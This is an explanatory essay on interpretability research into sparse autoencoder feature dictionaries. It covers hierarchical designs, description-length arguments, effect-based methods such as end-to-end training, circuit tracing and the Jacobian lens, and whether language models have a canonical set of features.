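Costa and colleagues' Matching Pursuit autoencoder chooses the best-fitting latents one at a time. It has no fixed levels or stored links, so the hierarchy shows up only in the order of selection. Suppose a bird produces the activation (1, 0.6), and the dictionary has one latent along (1, 0) for "animal" and one along (0, 1) for what distinguishes birds. The encoder picks "animal" first because it fits with a value of 1, compared with 0.6 for the other latent. It then picks the other latent to explain the remaining (0, 0.6).

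This procedure doesn't prevent a latent from representing the whole bird. A latent along (1, 0.6) would fit with a value of about 1.17, so the encoder would pick it first and leave no remainder. The "animal" latent would stay inactive, which is absorption.

Cao and colleagues report that the method recovered a known hierarchy in artificial data that neither Matryoshka nor an ordinary autoencoder could fully reconstruct. But on GPT-2 Small, it did significantly worse than TopK on absorption and splitting. The whole-bird latent may explain this, but they didn't test whether it does. A design that recovers an artificial hierarchy can still fail to keep general latents intact in a language model.

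### What the benchmark scores measure

In SAEBench, the benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, Matryoshka leads on five of the eight metrics, although its reconstruction is only middling. It is also the only design whose absorption didn't get worse as dictionaries widened. Martin-Linares and Ling add that it is best or close to best at probing with a few latents, removing a chosen concept, and removing misleading correlations.

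The absorption result matters most because nesting is meant to correct absorption and should produce the observed difference in how the designs respond to width. A small lead on interpretability or probing is weak evidence of a better dictionary, since Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries scored close to trained ones on both.

Low absorption isn't evidence of a correct hierarchy. C²R more than halved the absorption rate of BatchTopK without using any levels. An absorption test measures whether the "starts with S" latent fires on S words, and it would give the same score if the dictionary placed "short" under an unrelated parent. Cao and colleagues therefore needed a separate score for links.

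### Is the tree in the model or in the method?

Researchers choose the number and size of the levels, so the depth of the tree is not a finding about GPT-2. Cao and colleagues trained both two-level trees, with 6,144 and 18,432 latents, and four-level trees, with 1,536, 3,072, 9,216 and 10,752, for this same model. All of these sizes are multiples of GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

A latent's level also doesn't measure how general its concept is. The first level tends to contain the latents that reduce the average error most, which depends on how often their concepts appear and how much of the activation they explain. A latent for a narrow but very common concept, such as one frequent punctuation mark, could therefore end up above a latent for a broad but rare one, such as "mammal".

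Another assumption is that every child has only one parent. Some words in WordNet have more than one, so Nava and Wyart had to choose a single parent for each of them to turn WordNet into a tree. "Blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square". If the language model represents such overlapping categories, a Tree SAE has to put the compound under only one of them. A Matryoshka dictionary doesn't have this problem because any combination of its latents can fire together.

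The most useful test would match the latents of two runs with different seeds and check whether matched children have matched parents. With 6,144 possible parents, parents assigned at random would almost never match, so even moderate agreement would be evidence of structure in the activations. But unstable latents would limit the comparison. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main TopK dictionaries, a latent reappeared in about 75% of other runs. If parents and children reappeared independently at that rate, both would appear only about 56% of the time.

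Martin-Linares and Ling repeatedly selected the same 197 latents, but each new dictionary inherited the selected latents' encoder rows. The result therefore shows that these latents stay useful when the rest of the dictionary changes, not that independent runs would find them.

A second comparison would vary the sizes of the levels. If "Monday" stays under "time words" whether the first level has 1,536 latents or 6,144, the link probably reflects something in the activations. If its parent changes with the size of the level, the method probably created the link. Training the same tree on a model with random weights would show how many coherent pairs the design produces when the model has learned no hierarchy.

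Even if all these tests agreed, the language model might not use the links between parents and children, since word statistics alone can give its vectors a hierarchy. Park and colleagues' intervention could be adapted to check this. If the model uses the links, strengthening a parent latent should make all of its children's typical next words more likely without changing the odds between one child's words and another's.

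## Does a hierarchy of features make the description compact?

A dictionary with 100,000 latents would be easier to accept as a model's inventory of features if its latents formed a few thousand families of parents and children, because one could then describe the list briefly. But a list with a brief description may still be endless, and other lists may have equally brief descriptions.

### Finite, unique and short

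An inventory of features can be finite, unique or short, and any two of these properties can hold without the third.

A finite and unique inventory can be very long. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studied the usual loss with a penalty on the sum of the latents' values. As in the "blue square" example, one latent that points in the same direction as an activation has a lower penalty than two that combine to reconstruct it. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary therefore has one latent for every distinct activation direction. If the reconstruction must be exact and the offset is fixed, every optimal dictionary must include all of these latents, so the list is unique but nearly as long as the data.

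A short inventory of features may not be unique. For example, if a feature's values fill a plane evenly, four latents along the axes describe them as briefly as four along the diagonals.

A unique set of features can be infinite and still have a short description. Suppose an idealized model gave every positive whole number n its own direction, at an angle of 1/n radians. There would be infinitely many directions, but the formula 1/n would specify the angle of each one.

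We learn little about a real model from finiteness alone. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so at the end of a 128-token text a given layer can produce at most 50,257¹²⁸ different activations, a number with 602 digits.

### Counting bits

Description length is a precise measure of how short a description is. Suppose a sender transmits a large set of activations to a receiver. The sender first transmits the dictionary, then specifies which latents fire for each activation and at what values. The description length is the total number of bits sent. If the dictionary doesn't reconstruct the activations exactly, the sender and receiver must agree on how much error to tolerate, or the sender must also transmit corrections.

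The best code for a set of possible messages spends log₂(1/p) bits on a message with probability p, so common messages get short codes. In the earlier example with three colours and three shapes, suppose all nine combinations are equally likely and every feature has strength 1. If one entry of a direction takes 7 bits, a direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions takes 5,376 bits. The two dictionaries then compare as follows:

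| | Six atoms | Nine compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Latents firing per input | 2 | 1 |
| Bits per input | log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 = 3.17 | log₂ 9 = 3.17 |
| Bits for the dictionary | 32,256 | 48,384 |

Sparsity favours the compound latents because only one fires per input. But naming one latent out of nine takes as many bits as naming one colour and one shape, so the compounds save nothing per input, and their dictionary takes 16,128 more bits. L0 leaves out both the number of alternatives to each active latent and the number of directions the sender has to store.

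Compounds can shorten the total description when colour and shape are correlated. Suppose red circles, green triangles and blue squares together make up 80% of inputs, and the other six combinations share the remaining 20% equally. Each colour and each shape still appears a third of the time, so coding them separately still takes 3.17 bits per input. Coding the combinations takes only 2.51 bits, because the common ones get short codes. The compounds therefore save 0.66 bits per input, which offsets their larger dictionary after about 24,000 inputs. If the three common combinations make up only 40% of inputs, offsetting the dictionary takes about 1.2 million inputs.

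With enough data, even a weak correlation justifies compounds under this code. However, the sender could keep the six atoms and use a different code for shape depending on the colour. This also takes 2.51 bits, and stating the extra codes takes far fewer bits than storing three more directions. So either the dictionary or the code can capture a correlation in the data, and the compounds are worth adding only if the code has to treat colour and shape separately.

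### Choosing a dictionary by compression

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed to choose dictionaries by description length instead of sparsity. They require that people can understand each latent without knowing which others are active, and so they add up the cost of each latent separately. They ignore the cost of the dictionary, because the sender transmits it only once and the data can be very large. If L0 latents fire out of D, and each value takes B bits, an activation costs at most

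L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where log₂ D is the number of bits that name one latent.

For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries directly would take 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate 13,993 bits for a dictionary with one latent for every possible 128-token text, but their formula adds 7 and 1,999, which gives 2,006. One of them explained in the forum discussion of *Interpretability as Compression* that they had multiplied the two numbers. The lower figure is still above 1,405, but the comparison favours the 25,000-latent dictionary, which loses 7% of the variance while the other two methods lose none.

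To select a width, they fix a tolerated error and train several dictionaries that meet it. They then round the latents' values as coarsely as the tolerance allows and choose the dictionary whose values take the fewest bits under the best code. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the dictionary with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes that several digits share. Narrower dictionaries with a higher L0 had latents for small fragments, while wider, sparser ones had latents that looked like whole digits from the training images. Minimizing L0 would have selected a dictionary of whole digits, so description length gave the more sensible answer in this case.

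The GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained allow a rough estimate for a language model. By the formula above, with 7 bits per value, the code takes 584 bits per token with 768 latents and 1,035 with 98,304. But the wider dictionary has a smaller error, 1.14 instead of 2.72. If the errors are Gaussian and differ only in size, correcting them to a fixed precision takes ½ log₂(2.72/1.14) fewer bits in each of the 768 dimensions, or about 480 fewer in total. The wider dictionary therefore saves about 30 bits per token, which adds up to the bits needed to store its directions after about 17 million tokens. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents adds about 110 bits per token to the code and removes about 110 from the correction. On this estimate, description length hardly depends on width over a 128-fold range.

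### Which splits does compression allow?

Ayonrinde and colleagues distinguish splits that introduce a new concept from splits that only recombine existing directions. For the second kind, they consider two features, A and B, that are either on or off. The dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three latents always give a lower L0, but they don't always take fewer bits.

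Suppose two features each appear on 10% of inputs. If they appear independently, both are present on 1% of inputs, and the two-latent dictionary takes 0.938 bits per input while the three-latent dictionary takes 0.954. If both are present on 5%, the two-latent dictionary still takes 0.938 bits, but the three-latent dictionary takes only 0.859. The two dictionaries take the same number of bits when both features are present on about 2.5% of inputs, two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

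For rare features, the threshold approaches 2.7 times the rate of co-occurrence expected by chance. Many related concepts in text surely occur together far more often than that, so this criterion would still permit many compounds. Counting the bits needed to describe the dictionary restricts them further. Suppose A and B each appear on one token in a thousand and share a tenth of their appearances. The extra latent then saves about 0.0005 bits per token, so it takes about 10 million tokens to save as many bits as its direction takes to describe, which is little text by the standards of dictionary training.

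Later work still uses the idea of compression but doesn't always measure it in bits. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) treat L0 as the length of the message and don't count the dictionary. In their simplified model, every concept that a dictionary of atoms represents adds its frequency to L0, and every concept it omits adds the same amount to the error, so the sum of L0 and error stays the same. A compound for two concepts that often occur together can lower this sum, so they conclude that the most efficient dictionary may mix concepts. That is a good reason not to equate brevity with interpretability, but part of the compound's advantage comes from measuring length by L0. In the example with nine equally likely shapes, compounds halve L0 without saving any bits.

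*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a charge for each latent to the training loss:

‖X − DR‖² + λ‖R‖₁ + Σₖ‖rₖ‖∞

X contains the activations, D the directions and R the latents' values. The last term sums each latent's largest value over all the data. An unused latent therefore adds nothing, and one that fires once adds as much as one that reaches the same value many times. The term is only a proxy for stored bits, but it restores the part of the description length that an ordinary sparsity penalty leaves out. Sharkey and others have since applied description length to a network's weights instead of its activations, as he discusses in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025).

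### What does a tree save?

Naming a parent and its child together takes fewer bits in a tree than in a flat list. Suppose there are 1,000 parents with 30 children each. In a flat list of all 31,000 latents, naming one latent takes 14.9 bits, so naming a parent and a child takes 29.8. In a tree, naming the parent takes 10.0 bits and picking out one of its children takes 4.9, so naming both takes 14.9. Letting the parent fire alongside the child therefore adds no bits for naming, though the sender still has to transmit a second value.

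A hierarchy gives a only slightly shorter description than absorption does. In an example from Ayonrinde and colleagues, an ordinary dictionary with absorption has one latent for "bird" and another for "animal other than a bird". A tree has one latent for "animal" and a second for "bird" that can fire only when the first does. The tree always takes fewer bits, but if animals appear on 10% of inputs and birds on 2%, it takes 0.541 bits per input compared with 0.544. Absorption has the lower L0 in this case, with an average of 0.10 active latents per input compared with 0.12 for the tree. Choosing by description length instead of L0 therefore favours the tree, but only slightly.

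A tree doesn't shorten the list of directions either, since it must still store one for every child. With 30,000 children, a dictionary with complete absorption stores 30,000 directions and the tree stores 31,000. The tree can use fewer bits for each child's direction by storing only how it differs from the parent's. If "short" produces the activation w1 + w2, the difference w2 is shorter than the sum by a factor of √2. Storing it to the same precision takes half a bit less per entry, which saves about 7% per child.

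The description of a family shrinks far more if its members share a small subspace. If 30 children lie in six dimensions, the sender needs 6 × 768 numbers for the subspace and 30 × 6 for the positions within it, a total of 4,788 instead of 23,040. This saving comes from the family's geometry and would be the same if the members were points on a curve instead of children of one parent.

The meta-latents that Leask and colleagues found appear to save even more. They describe each of the dictionary's 49,152 directions using about four of 2,304 shared directions, which reduces the dictionary to about 6% of its original size. But they explain only 55% of the variance in the original directions. If the sender also has to transmit the rest to the original precision, the saving falls to about 2%.

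Rare leaves limit how compact any tree can be. If a leaf saves 50 bits each time it fires, it must fire 108 times in the data to save more than the 5,376 bits needed to encode its direction. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common leaf is proportional to i^−1.5. Then with ten times as much text, about 4.6 times as many leaves are worth including. If the supply of rare concepts is unlimited, the list of leaves in the shortest description keeps growing with the data, though more slowly. For the same frequencies, Michaud and colleagues calculate that the loss falls in proportion to width^−0.5 if tiling doesn't use up the width. Halving the loss then takes four times as many latents.

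### Does the number of families level off?

If a hierarchy organizes the list, then as dictionaries get wider, the number of broad latents should level off while the number of narrow ones keeps rising. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a pattern like this. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a close match in every wider one. The wider dictionaries had a similar number of broad latents and a larger number of narrow ones. When they instead sorted the same texts into more and more clusters, all the clusters became smaller.

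In the widest dictionary for one of the models, they found 114,762 pairs of parents and children, including a chain from "Music" through "Jazz" to "John Coltrane". Each pair has only one child, so at least 16,310 of the 131,072 latents, or 12%, have no parent. The number of separate families could be much larger, because some children may have several parents. The pairs also come from latents that fire together, and Cao and colleagues found that this criterion links unrelated concepts. Finding out whether the number of families levels off would require repeating the count at several widths with a stricter test for parents.

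A broad latent can become narrower in a larger dictionary and broad again in a still larger one. Peng and colleagues examined a latent for words starting with "a" on four groups of words, which started with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a dictionary of 512 latents, it fired on at least 88% of the words in each group. At 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent fired on only 24 to 39% of the words in three of the groups, and at 131,072 it fired on at least 93% in all four. The main cause of the drop was probably a tighter limit on how many latents the narrower dictionaries could use per text, because the drop disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave them the same limit as the widest dictionary.

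Dorrell's results also suggest that the training objective affects how much hierarchy appears. He proved that, with a penalty on the sum of the latents' values, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another one does, unless the two point in the same direction. He checked about 14 million pairs from 3,700 latents in a GPT-2 dictionary trained with this penalty and found no violations. A TopK dictionary doesn't have this penalty and can keep parents and children together if it is allowed to use enough latents. The number of families in a dictionary therefore isn't a direct count of families in the language model.

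Counting near-duplicates is a simpler way to see how many latents are distinct. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports such counts for Pythia 160M. At the narrowest width, about 3,000 latents, and an L0 of about 32, a ReLU dictionary had 247 near-duplicates, a TopK dictionary had 15, and a Matryoshka dictionary had almost none. A Matching Pursuit dictionary reconstructed best but had 874, more than a quarter of its latents, so it found far fewer distinct directions than it has latents.

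The best evidence for a plateau comes from a toy network. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares the problem to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The network had 64 hidden neurons and learned three simple tasks, so the number of meaningful features it could have was limited. As the dictionary grew from 32 to 1,024 latents, the estimated number of features levelled off when the sparsity penalty's weight was 0.1 or more, but kept growing when it was 0.01. A weight of 10 suppressed the features entirely.

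A plateau by itself is weak evidence that the list is complete, because the penalty can cause it. Dorrell proved that, at a penalty weight of λ, a new latent can lower the loss only if some activation has an error longer than λ/2. A strong penalty therefore stops the list from growing even when small features are missing. In the toy network, the known tasks make the plateau more convincing, but researchers have no such check for a language model.

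### How much does the shortest description rule out?

One objection to choosing features by description length is that the answer depends on the code, the amount of data and the tolerated error. For the nine equally likely shapes, changing the code is enough to change the answer. If the sender codes each latent's on/off state separately, as Ayonrinde and colleagues do, the six atoms take 5.51 bits per input and the nine compounds take 4.53. The compounds now give the shorter description even though colour and shape are independent, because this code can't use the fact that exactly one colour is present. Stating that fact once would bring both back to 3.17 bits, and the atoms would again give the shorter total description because their dictionary is smaller.

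The tolerated error could also change the ranking. A reader of the forum version asked whether one dictionary might give a shorter description at a coarse tolerance and another at a fine one. One of the paper's authors expected this to happen when all values have the same precision, but they hadn't tested it rigorously.

A defender could reply that the shortest description needn't be exact to be useful. If many reasonable codes favor the same broad range of dictionaries, they still rule out most others. Raw activations and a latent for every possible text are far outside that range. The partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues built would probably be outside it too. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for trained dictionaries. In a model with 2,304 dimensions, correcting the larger error would take about 560 more bits per token, if the errors are Gaussian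 and everything else is equal.

The reply is weaker for the choices that matter most here. In the calculations above, description length barely differed between a tree and absorption, or between GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 98,304 latents. It is the same for two sets of axes for the same plane. Description length may therefore rule out most conceivable dictionaries but leave many that contain different features.

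Peng and colleagues prove that the choice is much narrower under conditions like those of Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, which compared only dictionaries of equal width. If a dictionary of atoms needs at most K latents per input, every other exact dictionary needs at least K on some input, and any with fewer latents in total needs at least 2K on some input. They call the number of latents per input "description length", but it isn't a number of bits.

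Parents and children again break the condition on varied combinations. For families that are common enough in the data, Peng and colleagues prove the weaker result that a wide enough dictionary with nearly the lowest error has latents that fire on almost the same inputs as the parent and each child. The child's direction can still vary, as it could in the "short" example. Their proof excludes absorption by assuming that a child can be strong while its parent is very weak, which is false if "starts with S" is always fully present on "short".

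## Can the model's own computation settle what the units are?

Many dictionaries have nearly the same description length, and description length doesn't measure what the model does with an activation. Another proposal is to define the units by their effects on later layers. Latents that change the model's output in the same way would count as one unit, and latents that change nothing would not count as units. If splitting mostly creates distinctions that the model never uses, this definition should undo much of the splitting.

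### Merging latents by their effects

A small change d to an activation changes the output by about Jd, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the activation's entries. Two directions have the same effect if Jd₁ = Jd₂, and a direction is inert if Jd = 0.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the later layers use only the first coordinate. The directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) then have the same effect, so the proposal merges them. A comparison of decoder directions would treat them as unrelated because they are perpendicular. The direction (0, 1) has no effect, so the proposal drops it. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that perpendicular decoder directions can have identical effects in this way.

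Their measure of causal similarity can't be used to merge split latents, however. It compares the effects of two latents on the same inputs, so it is zero for latents that never fire together. The latents for lower-case "l" and capital "L" would score zero even if later layers treated them identically. Testing whether they should be merged would require adding each latent's direction to the same activations and comparing the resulting changes in the output.

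### Training a dictionary on the model's output

Dan Braun and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built effects into the training itself in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Their end-to-end autoencoder doesn't have to reconstruct the activation. Its output replaces the activation, the rest of the model runs as usual, and the loss compares the resulting predictions ŷ with the original predictions y:

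loss = KL(ŷ, y) + λ·S(f)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart two sets of next-token probabilities are, and is zero when they agree. S(f) is the usual sparsity penalty.

An autoencoder trained this way could produce the right predictions by a route through the later layers that the model doesn't normally take. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version with an extra penalty on differences from the original activations at every later layer. They compared three dictionaries for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that harm its predictions by similar amounts:

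| Training target | L0 | Latents that ever fire | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at this layer (ordinary) | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary dictionary uses about twice as many latents per token as the others. Much of what it describes must therefore have little effect on the model's predictions.

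Training on the output alone gave quite different latents from two seeds, though, whereas the other two methods gave similar latents from both. Braun and colleagues conclude that many different sets of latents can produce the same predictions through different paths in the network. The penalty on later layers restores agreement between seeds, but only by bringing back part of the requirement to reconstruct activations.

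Their most striking example comes from a map of two dictionaries' latents at layer 10, with similar directions placed close together. One region contained 593 latents from the ordinary dictionary and only two from the dictionary trained on the output and later layers. The 593 latents all pointed partly away from the direction along which GPT-2's activations vary most. This variation comes mainly from the first token of each text, where the activations are extremely large.

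To test whether the direction matters elsewhere, they replaced each activation's component along it with the component from another text, at every position after the first. This hardly changed the model's predictions (the KL divergence was 0.01), and it had a smaller effect than the same replacement along any of the other 29 directions they tested. An ordinary autoencoder has to reproduce variation along this direction because it contributes to the reconstruction error, while the end-to-end version can ignore most of it.

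These 593 latents in the ordinary dictionary are not necessarily wasted, because some are individually interpretable and the inert direction is only one component of each. They also make up less than 2% of the roughly 33,000 latents in that dictionary that ever fire.

End-to-end training seemed to reduce splitting for some words. In layer 6, the ordinary dictionary had separate latents for "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "posted by". The corresponding latents in the dictionary trained on the output and later layers fired on "by" or "from" in many contexts. But in another region of the map, that dictionary had 48 latents, mostly for the marker that separates documents, where the ordinary dictionary had two. So training on effects can move splitting to other parts of the dictionary as well as reduce it.

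The method takes 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, because every step also runs the later layers. Later work has adapted its central idea. Martin-Linares and Ling used estimated effects on predictions to choose which latents to keep. Anthropic's circuit tracing trains a replacement for parts of the model and requires it to match each layer's output, partly to avoid the unnatural routes that training on the final output allows.

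### Grouping latents by hand

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses transcoders instead of autoencoders. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, so its latents describe a step of computation. In the paper's cross-layer version, a latent takes its input from the activation at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest versions have 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic.

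They then draw an attribution graph, which traces how the model arrives at its next token on one prompt. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the likely next tokens, and error nodes for what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. An edge shows how much one node contributes to another. If a latent has the value 2 and its weight to a later latent is 0.5, it contributes 1 to that latent's input. These contributions add up because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, and those patterns determine how information moves between tokens.

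Splitting complicates even simple graphs. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Three latents fire on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three latents contribute to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat them as a single unit, called a supernode.

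This is the proposal to merge latents by their effects, applied to one prompt at a time. The researchers group latents by hand, sometimes because they fire in similar contexts and sometimes because they have similar connections or similar effects on the output. They tried clustering latents automatically by decoder direction or by their connections in the graph, but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

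Researchers test a supernode by reversing the sign of its latents' values and measuring what changes. For example, reversing the "Digital" supernode weakened the latents that promote "DA". With attention fixed, the direct effect of one latent on the next is almost guaranteed to match the graph, because both come from the same weights. A more demanding test is whether the graph also predicts the indirect effects further downstream.

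The size of a group also affects the result. Reversing the group that promotes "A" as the second letter hardly changed the answer, partly because this group had only one latent, while the group for the first letter had six. The effect appeared when the researchers made the intervention five times as strong. A weak effect may therefore mean that a unit is unimportant or that the researchers have left out some of its latents.

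Merging can't always be left until after training. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, and the latents became less general as the transcoder grew. A supernode for "say 'during'" would have different members on different prompts, making it hard to check whether the model uses the same mechanism each time.

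*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* describes a way to automate the grouping by measuring how latents respond when one concept in a prompt changes, then grouping those that respond alike. On two graphs about capital cities, the groups were easier to interpret than clusters based on geometry. The selected latents retained much of the graphs' influence on the output, but this doesn't show whether they were grouped correctly, because it measures only which latents the method keeps. Two graphs about closely related facts are also a small test for a method meant to replace human judgement.

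### How much do the graphs explain?

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' input that comes from latents or tokens instead of errors. Replacement is stricter because it counts only influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt. On a representative prompt for the 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

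The two kinds of transcoder explain almost the same share of each node's input, so the difference in replacement scores probably comes mostly from path length. In another example, the average path from prompt to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If 80% of the influence survives each step with the cross-layer transcoder and 78% with separate ones, about 60% and 40% survive the whole path. These rough estimates are close to the reported scores.

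Cross-layer transcoders shorten paths by merging latents that repeat the same information from layer to layer. On an analogy about capitals and countries, separate transcoders gave a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to latents in the first layer. However, the longer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark latents that strengthened one another over several layers, and the shorter graph does not show this interaction. If the interaction happens in the model itself, merging the latents has removed part of the mechanism.

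The graphs predict local effects fairly well. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. When the researchers disturbed the model and its replacement in the same way, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but they diverged more over later layers. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on this test, so finer units didn't make the replacement more faithful.

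In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The successes are good evidence that groups of latents can describe real steps in a computation, but they don't support an inventory that covers the model's behaviour in general. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe later replications and extensions of the method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

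### A direction for every word

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a method from July 2026 that doesn't require training a dictionary. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed it to find which concepts a model's activations are "poised to verbalize" (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). It measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts.

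The result is a list with one entry for each token in the model's vocabulary. Roughly, the direction for token t is

vₜ = E[∂ℓₜ/∂x]

where x is the activation, ℓₜ is the logit of the token when the model produces its output, and E is the average over contexts. A push along this direction makes the model more likely to say the token later.

The vocabulary fixes the length of this list, so researchers can't split its entries by making it longer. The list also doesn't depend on a random seed, and the average should converge to one result with enough text. It is therefore much closer to unique than a trained dictionary.

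The entries also seem to be general. In Anthropic's example, once the entry for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The latents for "during", by contrast, divided a single output among many contexts. Anthropic also reports that the entries affect the model's performance on tasks that involve deliberate reasoning, although they are smaller in magnitude than its other representations.

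But the list of what the model is ready to put into words, even if well defined, is far from complete and may leave out most of the model's features. When the researchers prevented Claude from using these representations, it could still hold a normal conversation. According to Anthropic, most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts and using correct grammar, doesn't depend on them. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates them in a band of intermediate layers.

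The entries needn't be atomic either. A vocabulary usually has separate tokens for "square", "Square" and "squares", so the list would start with splits that come from spelling. A concept that takes several tokens to name has no entry of its own. The vocabulary gives a unique list partly because the tokenizer's designers settled these questions before the model learned anything.

Averaging derivatives has drawbacks too. A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and a large change can have a different effect. Averaging can also cancel opposite effects. If a direction raises a token's logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it changes the logit in every context.

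The main results concern Claude, whose weights outsiders can't inspect. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and a commenter on Hugging Face describes using the lens on the open model Qwen3.6-27B to find faults in a prompt. Researchers can therefore apply the lens to models other than Claude, but these examples are much too small to confirm Anthropic's broader claims about how models use these representations.

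### Which effects count?

Whether two latents have the same effect depends on what we measure. The three "Digital" latents are interchangeable when the model is writing an acronym, but the difference between "digital" and "Digital" would matter if it had to copy the word exactly. A coarse measure of the output would merge the base64 latents for letters and digits, but one that included the probability of another digit would separate them.

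Whether a direction merits its own latent can also depend on which tokens are counted. GPT-2's inert direction is inert only after the first position. At the first position, the dictionary trained on the output and later layers reproduced it almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.996, compared with 0.262 at later positions.

Averaging also gives rare features little weight, as it does in ordinary training. A latent that changes the predictions by a KL divergence of 1 on one token in a million has an average effect of 0.000001. This is far below the 0.01 that made GPT-2's direction look inert, so the latent would be left off the list.

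Fixing the inputs and outputs in advance still wouldn't give a unique list, because hardly any two latents have exactly the same effect, so merging them requires a tolerance. Suppose latents count as the same when their effects have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and three latents have effects that point at 0°, 20° and 40° in a plane. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.94 and should merge, but the outer two have a similarity of only 0.77 and shouldn't, so any grouping breaks the rule for at least one pair.

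If the later layers respond linearly, we also can't use effects on the output to choose between different descriptions of the same subspace. The effect of a "blue square" direction is then the sum of the effects of "blue" and "square". Ablating any of the three directions would change the output, whichever of them the dictionary contains.

Nonlinear steps can provide more information about what the units are. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(blue + square − 1), and both features have strength 1. Its output is 1, and removing either feature lowers it to 0. Removing both also lowers it to 0, so the joint effect is 1, while the separate effects add up to 2. This mismatch shows that the neuron responds to the combination. But another neuron may respond to "blue" alone, and then the model uses both "blue" and "blue square".

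Claude 3.5 Haiku's arithmetic shows something similar in a real model. When it adds 36 and 59, it has separate latents for each number's exact value, rough size and last digit. Reversing the latents for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 and left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact. Reversing the latents for the rough sizes disrupted that estimate but didn't change the last digit. The coarse and fine descriptions of 36 both affect the computation, so a test of causal importance gives no reason to keep only one.

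Ameisen and colleagues, drawing on their work with supernodes, likewise expect that a better method will have to represent concepts at several levels of abstraction, because researchers need different levels for different questions. Shi and colleagues also describe methods that decompose the model's weights instead of its activations, which is another way to base the units on the computation.

A causal grouping would be more convincing if it predicted effects on new prompts. Researchers could form a "say 'during'" group from six of the twelve prompts, fix its members, and test whether suppressing it has the expected effect on the other six. They could then repeat the process with a transcoder of a different width. If the two groups had the same effects on new prompts, each would be a better candidate for one of the model's own units than any single latent in it.

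## Does the failure to find a canonical set show that none exists?

Neither sparse autoencoders, description length nor effects on later layers have singled out one list of features. It is tempting to conclude that language models have no such list. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. If a model had a canonical set of features, a good enough method would find it.
2. Sparse autoencoders are good enough.
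3. Sparse autoencoders don't converge on one set.
4. Therefore the model has no canonical set.

If the premises are true, it follows that no canonical set exists. Leask and colleagues, whose experiments supply part of the evidence, don't draw that conclusion. They write that they are "uncertain whether canonical units of analysis exist" and point out that they studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

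There is strong evidence that dictionaries do not converge on the same latents. The latents differ with the dictionary's width, its seed and the text it was trained on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review by Sharkey and colleagues, describes an example of the effect of training text from Kissane and colleagues. Dictionaries trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats did.

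However, common latents mostly converge across runs. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) compared TopK dictionaries from separate runs on Pythia 160M. The average cosine similarity between matched latents was 0.96 for the most frequent latents and 0.51 for the rarest.

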